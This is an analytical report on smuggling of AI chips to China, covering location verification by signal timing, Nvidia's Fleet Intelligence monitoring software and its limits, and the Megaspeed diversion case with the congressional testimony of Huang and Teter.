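# Can chipmakers be trusted to report diverted AI chips?

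## Chip diversion, tracking and the seller's conflict of interest

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first built to draw images on screens. A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and training a language model consists largely of such calculations. This section concerns the chips used in data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as having faster memory than gaming chips and circuits made for AI work. The American company Nvidia is their leading designer, and its H100 is so common that analysts count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

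The United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China, but some reach China anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Exchanging signals with a working chip can now show roughly where it is. Nvidia could run such checks itself, but its revenue comes from the customers it would be checking.

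### The controls and the agency behind them

Export controls forbid selling or passing on certain goods to named countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. It has been extending them since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, which has both military and civilian uses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

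The controls have never been a flat ban, and Washington has both tightened and loosened them. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, but it dropped that restriction in July. Washington later agreed to sales of the stronger H200. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran expected that decision to help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

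By contrast, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers headquartered in the US. BIS cited the risk of diversion as the reason. The rule also covers large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies over the internet. BIS (2026) said this was meant to close a way around the limits on physical shipments.

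BIS can ask a company for its sales records and send agents to visit a buyer and check that the goods are there. It did both in 2025 in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). But the agency is small for the job and loses track of most chips once they leave the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

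### How a chip travels, and where it leaves the path

Nvidia designs its chips and has them manufactured by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell then mounts the chips in servers, which it sells to a distributor or directly to a cloud company. The cloud company may be a neocloud, a newer firm whose main business is renting out AI chips. The final user may be someone on another continent who rents the chips by the hour.

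A chip may be sold several times between Nvidia and the person whose work runs on it, and Nvidia may be a party to only the first sale. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain. He has a point. Employees used to track chips by watching the production run and following the sealed crates to their destination. That method, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls expensive and open to abuse, does not scale to millions of chips.

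Diversion means moving a lawfully sold product to a place or user it was not authorised for. Usually, a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave this account in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

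The best public estimate of the total comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing. Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling comes to light, so Epoch AI had to guess. Its median guess was 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

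Two of the alleged diversion cases, one concerning employees of Super Micro and the other Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the listed volume. Courts have yet to settle most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But if the allegations are roughly right, most of the known volume left through the kind of large, ordinary trade customers that a chipmaker or its server partners deal with directly, and comparatively little through students and market traders.

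### What a timing signal can show

Location verification is any check of where a chip is, whether by inspection, signed statement or signal timing. The timing method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

Suppose that a buyer has promised to keep a chip in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, stands in Singapore. It sends the chip a short message, and the chip returns a reply that it has signed with a secret key built into the hardware, so that no other chip could have produced it. The server measures 10 milliseconds between sending and receiving. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the 10 milliseconds include the journey out and the journey back. Therefore:

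distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland beyond it. This would hold even if the signal travelled by radio, at almost 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would then be 1,500 km. However, the check does not pinpoint the chip, which could be anywhere in a circle that includes the whole Malay peninsula, much of Sumatra and Jakarta.

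A slow reply is much less useful than a fast one. Signals take detours and wait in queues, so a chip that is where it should be might take 25 milliseconds to reply. That reply would show only that the chip is within 2,500 km, which no longer rules out Hainan. The checker can try again and keep the fastest result, or use other landmark servers, but repeated slow replies don't by themselves prove that the chip has been moved.

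CSIS reports that some critics think smugglers could fake the result using proxies or artificial delays. The objection about delays seems weak, because added delay makes a chip look farther away than it is, and the smuggler needs it to look nearer. A proxy close to the landmark server does not help either unless it holds the chip's secret key. Stealing that key, or tampering with the part of the chip that guards it, would compromise the check, and CSIS notes that the draft of the leading bill on the subject did not settle what should happen then. An early proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judged the timing method hard to falsify and good enough for export enforcement, though far less precise than GPS. GPS is a poor fit because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

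CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Companies would also have to pay for staff, audits and inspections. A more serious obstacle than cost is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. The servers would measure the same timing for a chip in Singapore whether it was serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

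### Four steps from signal to consequence

A measurement of this kind stops nothing on its own. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the results as leads, which physical inspections then have to follow up. Between the chip and any consequence lie four steps:

1. Someone collects the data.
2. Someone judges whether an odd or missing result has an innocent explanation.
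3. Someone reports the suspicious cases to an authority.
4. The authority acts on the report.

A chipmaker that runs its own tracking controls everything up to the authority's door.

A chipmaker might never collect the data that would reveal diversion. It might leave the tracking feature switched off, or make it optional, in which case customers with something to hide will decline. It might also check on its chips for a purpose other than detecting diversion. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a visit by Nvidia personnel, who, by this account, wanted to know whether the equipment had been installed properly. Tracking coverage is also still limited. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia now intends to require of neoclouds outside the US, covered just over 100,000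 data-centre chips at the end of November 2026, by Nvidia's count.

The chipmaker has even more leeway when it must judge a customer's explanation. Suppose 500 of a customer's 10,000 chips stop responding, and the customer says they are in storage until a new building has power. This could easily be true, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at the same time, and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. The chipmaker can accept the explanation, ask for photographs or send an inspector that week, and the data don't determine which it should do. Diverted chips can therefore go unnoticed without anyone at the company lying, if staff give a good customer the benefit of the doubt.

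A chipmaker may conclude that a customer is diverting chips, stop selling to it and tell no one. That keeps the company out of further trouble, but the chips already diverted stay where they are and the customer can turn to another supplier. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

None of these failures requires bad faith. Most chip companies lack the long experience with sensitive exports that defence firms have, as the think tank CNAS (2025) observed, and may miss warnings simply because they are inexperienced. Outsiders can't easily tell such a seller from one that would rather not know about diversion. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true whether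 Nvidia had investigated its customers thoroughly or hardly at all.

Even a perfect report can achieve nothing if the authority does not act on it. The Commerce and Justice departments point to seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), one source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI.

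### What the seller stands to lose either way

The chipmaker has a conflict of interest because it earns its money when it sells the chip, and keeps that money even if the chip is later diverted. If it reports the diversion, it can lose the customer and that customer's future orders. It also invites investigators to ask what it knew when it made the sale. Other buyers may be scared off too. Transformer describes Nvidia's worry that with tracking it would lose the trust of customers overseas, and with it market share. The harm from a diverted chip, meanwhile, falls mostly on the public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang at the December hearing of having spent years boosting profits at the expense of national security.

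Chipmakers also have reasons to report diversion honestly. A company that breaks export law risks penalties, and a smuggling scandal damages its reputation. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than eleven hours, two days before he faced the Senate. The need for future licences may matter more than penalties or reputation. Nvidia needs permission from BIS for a growing share of its foreign sales, especially since the November 2026 rule, and BIS can make permission hard to get for a seller it distrusts.

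AI chips are also scarce, as CNAS (2026) stressed in arguing that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. In a shortage, a chipmaker that drops a suspicious customer can probably sell the same chips to somebody else, so it loses less revenue by being honest than it would in a glut.

A chipmaker that reports diverted chips is fairly certain to lose orders soon. If it stays silent, penalties and disgrace come later, and mostly if someone else discovers the diversion. How far the law changes this incentive to stay silent depends on the size of the penalties and on whether a company is better off reporting diversion or not looking for it.

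### Who receives the signal

Two ways to address a chipmaker's conflict of interest are to increase the penalties for not reporting diverted chips and to send the tracking data to someone else. The signal recipient, the party that gets this data first and decides what counts as a problem, could be the chipmaker, a government or an independent checker.

The chipmaker knows its products and customers best, but it has the conflict of interest just described. A government has no sales to protect, and US authorities have already tried tracking shipments themselves by hiding devices in server shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). But foreign customers may dislike an American agency watching their data centres even more than they dislike Nvidia doing it,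 and the agency has limited staff and political will. CSET would let BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties be responsible for reporting a misplaced chip. It recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Chip tracking is too new to show which of these recipients works best. The controls date from 2022, and Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence only in 2025, so there is no long record of chipmakers deciding how to respond to signs of diversion involving a valuable customer. Other industries have faced similar decisions for decades. Opioid distributors and banks have had to report suspicious customers, cigarette makers have tracked their own products, and makers of satellite terminals and machine tools have sold equipment that can report its location.

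## Nvidia's move from opposing built-in tracking to requiring its own tool

Nvidia's record on tracking goes back only to May 2025, when Huang said he saw no evidence of smuggling. Since then the company has argued against remote controls in chips, released optional monitoring software, and later told foreign neoclouds that they must use it.

### From "no evidence" to a compulsory tool

Huang told reporters that month that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Lawmakers from both parties were then proposing the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers verify where their chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who had designed chips, was planning his own bill. He told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available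 and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

The idea of built-in tracking soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China. In late July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, questioned the company about the H20, which Nvidia hoped to resume selling there. The regulator suspected that the chip might have features for tracking its location or shutting it down remotely. It attributed both claims to American AI experts, in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The US government was in fact interested in tracking. On 5 August Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official on possible software or physical changes to chips.

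Nvidia replied to the suspicions within days. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have" a backdoor, which is a hidden way past a device's security, or a kill switch, which lets an outsider disable the device. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

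Meanwhile, Nvidia was building software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had demonstrated it privately, in a story carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. By then, US prosecutors had brought cases against rings that had allegedly tried to take more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

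Nvidia soon publicly announced the software as an opt-in service for spotting power surges, hot spots and failing parts. The company did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and it repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggested that the software could deter smugglers, but noted that customers could decline to install it.

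In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private talks, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (article of 12 November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster has legislation to promote, and nobody else has described these talks. His account is still easy to believe, because Nvidia had announced software of this kind three months before the association's letter.

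On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the US to use the software, which it now called Fleet Intelligence. It presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and a national-security team, and said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia was in some difficulty at the time. Its board had reinstated Huang about a week earlier, eleven days after reportedly forcing him to resign, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The press had reported on his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and House lawmakers were to question him the next day. The new BIS licensing rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil was eleven days old.

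Nvidia's requirement to use Fleet Intelligence is new, and so is its stated purpose. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporters who saw the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia could fairly say that it never reversed its position on hardware, since Fleet Intelligence is software and the company still rejects kill switches. The timing suggests that outside pressure had a lot to do with the new requirement. Because it is company policy, Nvidia could relax it once Congress loses interest, which makes it harder to rely on.

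### What the software measures

Most of the data Fleet Intelligence collects is meant to help data centre operators find chips that are overheating, idle or about to fail, and has nothing to do with export controls.

According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, a customer applies to Nvidia for access to the tool, and Nvidia reviews the application. The customer then installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with a code. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, clock speed, workload and memory, and collects data on the server's processor, disks and network. Nvidia (2026) says the agent uses under 1 percent of the processor's time and under 100 megabytes of memory. The agent only reads data and cannot change how a chip runs, which customers can check because Nvidia has published the agent's source code.

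Every few moments the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

To verify a chip's identity, the service uses attestation, a procedure in which the chip proves with a cryptographic signature that it is genuine:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its internal software and settings.
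2. The GPU signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the chip, which traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares them with the values that a genuine, unaltered chip should give, and returns a pass or a fail.

The service repeats this daily or whenever the customer asks. A program imitating a GPU would fail because it could not produce the signature.

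Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It does not work on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, which is a large gap given how common the H100 is. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the company was examining options for older chips, but the May 2026 release still left Hopper out. Fleet Intelligence can monitor a Hopper chip's temperature and workload, but without attestation, it relies on the customer's own server to identify the chip.

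### How it infers location

Nvidia has explained much less about location. The official who spoke to Reuters said that the software would estimate it from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers (the timing method), about as precisely as other internet services do.

Timing is hard to fake only if the chip itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. According to Reuters' sources, the location feature would use the same security functions as attestation. But in its launch post, Nvidia describes signatures only as a check that a chip is genuine and unaltered, and does not connect them with location. If Nvidia instead times replies from the agent, which is ordinary software, a smuggler could keep one server in Malaysia that replies promptly and passes along signed measurements from chips in Shenzhen. The chips would pass the identity check, and the delay would be consistent with a location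 in Malaysia. Nvidia has not said whether its design prevents this.

The dashboard also sorts machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as one data centre, state or country. The customer creates the groups. In later versions, it also supplies the zone's name when it enrols a machine, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. A zone named "Kuala Lumpur" therefore shows where the customer says its machines are, which is not a verified location.

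The service does store location separately. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention one data field for location and another for the location of a compute zone. Neither the launch post nor the user guide explains how the service fills in these fields. An auditor would need to know, because a location Nvidia measured is much stronger evidence than one the customer typed in.

### Who holds the data, and what reaches BIS

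The readings go to Nvidia's cloud service, but the customer manages them. The customer chooses how long the service keeps them (365 days by default) and can download a list of its chips as a spreadsheet. A data centre with no outside connection can run the agent offline and save the readings as local files, and Nvidia then receives nothing unless the customer sends the files on. Nvidia also gathers fault data from all its users to help predict breakdowns, but it says this data is anonymous, so it would presumably be little help in finding a particular missing chip.

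It is less clear what BIS receives. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". This most naturally means that BIS asks a customer about its chips and the customer produces a report. Stanciuc writes that the records "feed" the audits, which sounds more automatic, but Nvidia has not described any direct connection to the agency.

Nvidia also has not said whether it would give BIS a customer's location data over the customer's objection. BIS can ask Nvidia for records, as it did over Megaspeed, so data on Nvidia's servers probably would not stay private. But BIS would first need a reason to ask. The more important case is when Nvidia's software shows something odd and BIS suspects nothing. Nvidia has not committed to telling BIS then, or even to having its own staff check locations between audits. It also has not said how long a chip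 can go without reporting before someone calls the customer.

In early December Nvidia went a little further with a new intelligence team that would monitor supply chains and coordinate with governments on possible diversions, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026). Such coordination could mean anything from promptly reporting every suspicious case to meeting occasionally. Until Nvidia sets a threshold and a deadline for reporting, outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

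### How much of the fleet it covers

Nvidia's figure of just over 100,000 covered chips is hard to interpret, because Nvidia gave no total to compare it with. The obvious comparison is the number of its data-centre chips in use outside the US, but there seems to be no good public estimate of that. Nvidia also did not say how many of the covered chips are abroad. Some are probably in the US, since one early customer was Lambda, an American cloud company.

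Rougher comparisons suggest that coverage is thin. Nvidia says its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Fleet Intelligence may cover fewer chips than Nvidia operates for itself. If each covered chip equals two H100s, the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025, and below the bottom of its range. The lawful fleet abroad is presumably much larger than the smuggled one.

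The new requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out many buyers:

- Neoclouds based in the US fall outside it, apparently even for the data centres that they run abroad.
- So do foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities, telephone companies, government bodies and manufacturers with their own data centres.
- Distributors and server makers handle chips before anyone switches them on, so there is no running server for an agent to report from.

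Nvidia did not define "neocloud" or give a starting date in its announcement. It also did not say whether the requirement covers chips it has already sold or what would happen to a company that refused.

The gap before installation may be the worst, because a shell company that ships its chips on and disappears would never run a data centre or enrol a server. The requirement suits cases where a real cloud company with data centres sends some of its chips elsewhere. It would have covered Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore.

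Even there, Nvidia has to compare the dashboard with sales records to notice missing chips. If a neocloud buys 4,000 chips, sends 1,000 to China and installs the agent only on the servers that hold the other 3,000, the dashboard will show 3,000 healthy chips in the right country. Nvidia can make the comparison more easily than anyone else when it knows who the final buyer is, but it has not said that it will.

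### Location checks and remote shutdown

Much of the public argument in 2025 conflated location checks with remote shutdown, although a tool can do one without the other. Fleet Intelligence is meant to locate chips, but its agent cannot shut them down.

People on several sides mixed up tracking and kill switches, or at least raised them together. The bill that Foster was planning in 2025 would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing a chip from starting up without a valid export licence. China's regulator asked about both features in the H20. Nvidia's August 2025 statement focused on kill switches. As Export Compliance Daily pointed out, the bill then before Congress did not require them, so Nvidia's most quotable arguments hardly applied to it.

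One of those arguments concerned the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for secure communications that the US government developed in the 1990s and that would let officials decipher calls. Nvidia argues that this built-in access let attackers tamper with the software and undermined confidence in American equipment. This is a good reason not to give outsiders a way into a chip, but a signed reply that puts the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore gives nobody access to the work the chip is doing, so the argument is a poor reason to object to it.

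Nvidia might still fear that location checks will lead to remote shutdown. Export Compliance Daily mentions policy experts who think a location requirement could open the way to more intrusive controls. Foster gave some grounds for that worry when he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A company that fears remote shutdown therefore has a reason to resist location checks even if it considers the checks themselves harmless. But that concern is about future laws, and Congress could address it by writing a bill that requires location checks and forbids remote shutdown.

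### Which objections survive

Nvidia's security objection still holds against hardware controls and remote shutdown, but it is now weak against software like Nvidia's own. Nvidia made this distinction itself in its August 2025 statement, which said that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without making its products less secure. Such software still carries some risk, since any program that sends data out of a data centre gives attackers another target, and a company's workload figures might interest its competitors. But Nvidia has evidently decided that those risks are acceptable for foreign neoclouds, so it could not easily argue that the same software would become dangerous if Congress required it.

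Nvidia has dropped one of the two conditions in its August 2025 sentence, "optional", for one class of customer, but has kept the other, "controlled by the user". User control reassures honest customers, who can read the code and see that nobody can interfere with their machines. It also limits what the tool can do against smuggling, because the user may be the smuggler. A more reliable check would have to leave the user less control, for example by having the chip sign every timed reply, which would make it more like the built-in tracking that Nvidia says its chips don't have.

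The industry association's claim of infeasibility has held up worst. By March 2026 Nvidia had announced software that could estimate location, and by November it was requiring it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist on the H100. The bill as drafted would also have accepted inspections or company statements in place of signals, and Nvidia already inspects customers' sites.

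"Untested" was a fairer complaint. Before the new requirement, Fleet Intelligence covered chips whose owners had chosen to install it, presumably mostly to keep their machines running well. Their experience shows that the software works at a scale of 100,000 chips, but it shows very little about how the software would hold up against a customer trying to deceive it. The association also represents companies other than Nvidia, some of which may not have attestation in their chips.

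Evidence from China supports the worry about foreign customers' trust. China's regulator summoned Nvidia when Washington had only discussed tracking, and Nvidia's later denials don't seem to have settled the matter. When Nvidia announced its tool in December 2025, foreign-policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200s that President Trump had just agreed to release. But China's government has its own reasons to prefer domestic chips, so its reaction is weaker evidence of how a neocloud in Thailand or Brazil would respond. Such a company may dislike the tracking but want the chips badly enough to accept it. By requiring the tool, Nvidia is in effect betting that most customers like this will accept tracking.

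The trust objection would be stronger against a system that sent data straight to the US government. With Fleet Intelligence, a foreign customer deals with a supplier it already relies on. If BIS received the signals first, the customer would have to let a foreign government monitor its data centre all the time. Nvidia's adoption of its own tool doesn't show that customers would accept that.

The cost of the software was never much of an obstacle. Nvidia built it as a data-centre management product, gives it away and says that it adds little load to the servers. The main expense would be checking on customers by comparing enrolments with sales, telephoning about chips that are not reporting and sending inspectors. These costs would grow with the number of chips and would fall on Nvidia, its customers or BIS, depending on who did the checking.

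### Why a customer might agree to tracking

The November 2026 BIS rule gives buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other listed countries a new reason to want tracking. Their suppliers now need a licence, and a buyer that can show where its chips are should have a better chance of approval.

Martin spoke to a reseller who reasoned this way, Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and feared that the rule might end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would use Fleet Intelligence "if this can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it".

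This comes from one salesman on the day of the announcement, and he was guessing that BIS would give credit for the tool, but his reasoning is sound. Before the rule, an honest buyer gained only better maintenance from Fleet Intelligence, and a smuggler could decline it without raising suspicion. If licences come to depend on tracking, a buyer who declines could lose the whole order. An honest buyer gives up little by accepting, but a smuggler has to get around the software or go without the chips.

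The weak point is that the buyer makes its promise before the chips arrive. A smuggler could promise to install the agent, take delivery and never enrol a server. A neocloud that hopes to buy more chips next year has a reason to keep its word, provided that somebody checks and holds up its next order if it doesn't. That threat wouldn't deter a shell company that plans to disappear. For such buyers, BIS or Nvidia would need leverage at the time of sale, such as delivering the chips in batches and releasing each batch only after the previous one had reported from the right place.

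The rule also changes Nvidia's incentives. Enrolling customers in Southeast Asia now helps it win licences and make sales, so it has good reason to spread the software widely but less reason to examine closely what the software reports. If Nvidia discovered that licensed chips had left Malaysia, it would lose one customer, and BIS could also become slower to approve every other order from the country.

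## Megaspeed and the gap between Nvidia's assurances and outside records

Before Nvidia required any neocloud to run its software, it checked on customers by inspecting them in person. The main public test of those checks is Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia said several times that it had found nothing wrong there. Reporters and lawmakers have since compared its assurances with customs records, statements from data-centre owners and testimony from Nvidia's own executives, and found many mismatches.

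### What Megaspeed is and how much it bought

Megaspeed has affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. It leases space from data-centre operators, so anyone counting its chips has to visit other companies' buildings, as well as any warehouses.

Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s in November 2025 alone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The chips were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Megaspeed also got chips through server makers, and Nvidia gave US officials a count of these indirect sales. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 chips too low, so Megaspeed must have bought at least that many.

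The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The next month, BIS agents accompanied by Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, and the agents interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

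### Nvidia's inspections in late 2025

Nvidia relied on post-shipment verification, a visit or inventory check after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its checks on Megaspeed had found everything in place. In December, it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses it checked, but it did not say how many chips it found.

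These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if everything was in place in November, nothing should have been missing in December. Nvidia may have meant in November that its inspectors had found everything they looked for, and Nvidia may then have looked further when Bloomberg asked about the rest. In that case the first assurance would have been honest, but it would have covered only part of Megaspeed's stock.

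Inspectors can miss chips if they work from an incomplete list. Suppose a supplier's records show 80,000 chips sold to a customer that has really received 130,000. The inspectors could visit every site, find all 80,000 and truthfully report that nothing is missing, without ever looking for the other 50,000. The supplier may not even know that the customer has those chips, because a server maker sold them. Nvidia's count for US officials also had a gap of 50,000 chips. If its inspectors worked from that count, their finding that nothing was missing doesn't cover the chips Nvidia had lost track of.

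The gap could have an innocent cause. Nvidia depends on server makers to tell it who bought the finished machines, and one of them might have reported late or named a different buyer. If Nvidia made the count soon after Commerce asked for records in May 2025, it could not have included the GB300s that arrived in November. But that shipment is only about a third of the gap.

Inspectors also need a way to match each machine to the list, usually by serial number. Otherwise, a customer could show them the same servers at two different sites. Hardware in warehouses is even harder to check, since a sealed crate may not contain what its label lists. Megaspeed may have had a good reason to store hardware, but stored chips earn no rental income, and a careful supplier would want to know why a customer had so many of them.

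Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. A Megaspeed affiliate might have signed the lease under another name, the hardware might have moved since the visit, or an operator might have been protecting a client. Nvidia could probably have settled the question by giving the dates of its visits and the names on the leases. Anyone, including the officials who received the list of operators, could have found the discrepancy by contacting the eight companies.

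### The claim to have "counted every one"

Huang went further than his company had. In October 2026 he claimed that Nvidia had studied every use Megaspeed made of its chips and had "counted every one", according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026). By then Nvidia had known for more than a year that the Commerce Department was asking about Megaspeed.

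On 1 December members of two House committees questioned Huang under oath. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or what background checks Nvidia had done. He said he used to think Megaspeed had "good operations". The committee published the full transcript three days later. In the committee's announcement, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the two chairmen counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

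The chairmen are critics of Huang and picked out unflattering passages. The head of a company as large as Nvidia need not know one customer's chip count by heart, but Huang had personally vouched for the count only weeks earlier. If he was repeating what his staff had told him, his claim was only as reliable as their work.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave lawmakers some reason to doubt that work in an interview the next day. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

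Some tolerance is reasonable, because any inventory of this size will contain clerical errors, and 50 chips is about 0.3 percent of what Megaspeed imported in November 2025 alone. But 50 GB300s are worth over $2 million, and smugglers do move chips in small batches. A customer that knew about the tolerance could divert 50 chips from each of several sites without exceeding it. A company that tolerates 50 unlocated chips also can't claim to have counted every one.

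Teter also questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the committee. Lawmakers had brought up Chinese companies' requests to buy licensed H200s from Nvidia through two firms that press reports had described as possible smuggling fronts. Preventing such diversion matters if the aim is to keep chips licensed for a civilian company away from the Chinese military.

It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the checks. Huang told the House that Teter ran export compliance and customer due diligence. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter replied that "it really wasn't him" and spoke of a group of about 52 people whose reporting lines were unclear (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Meeks gathered that nobody was really in charge.

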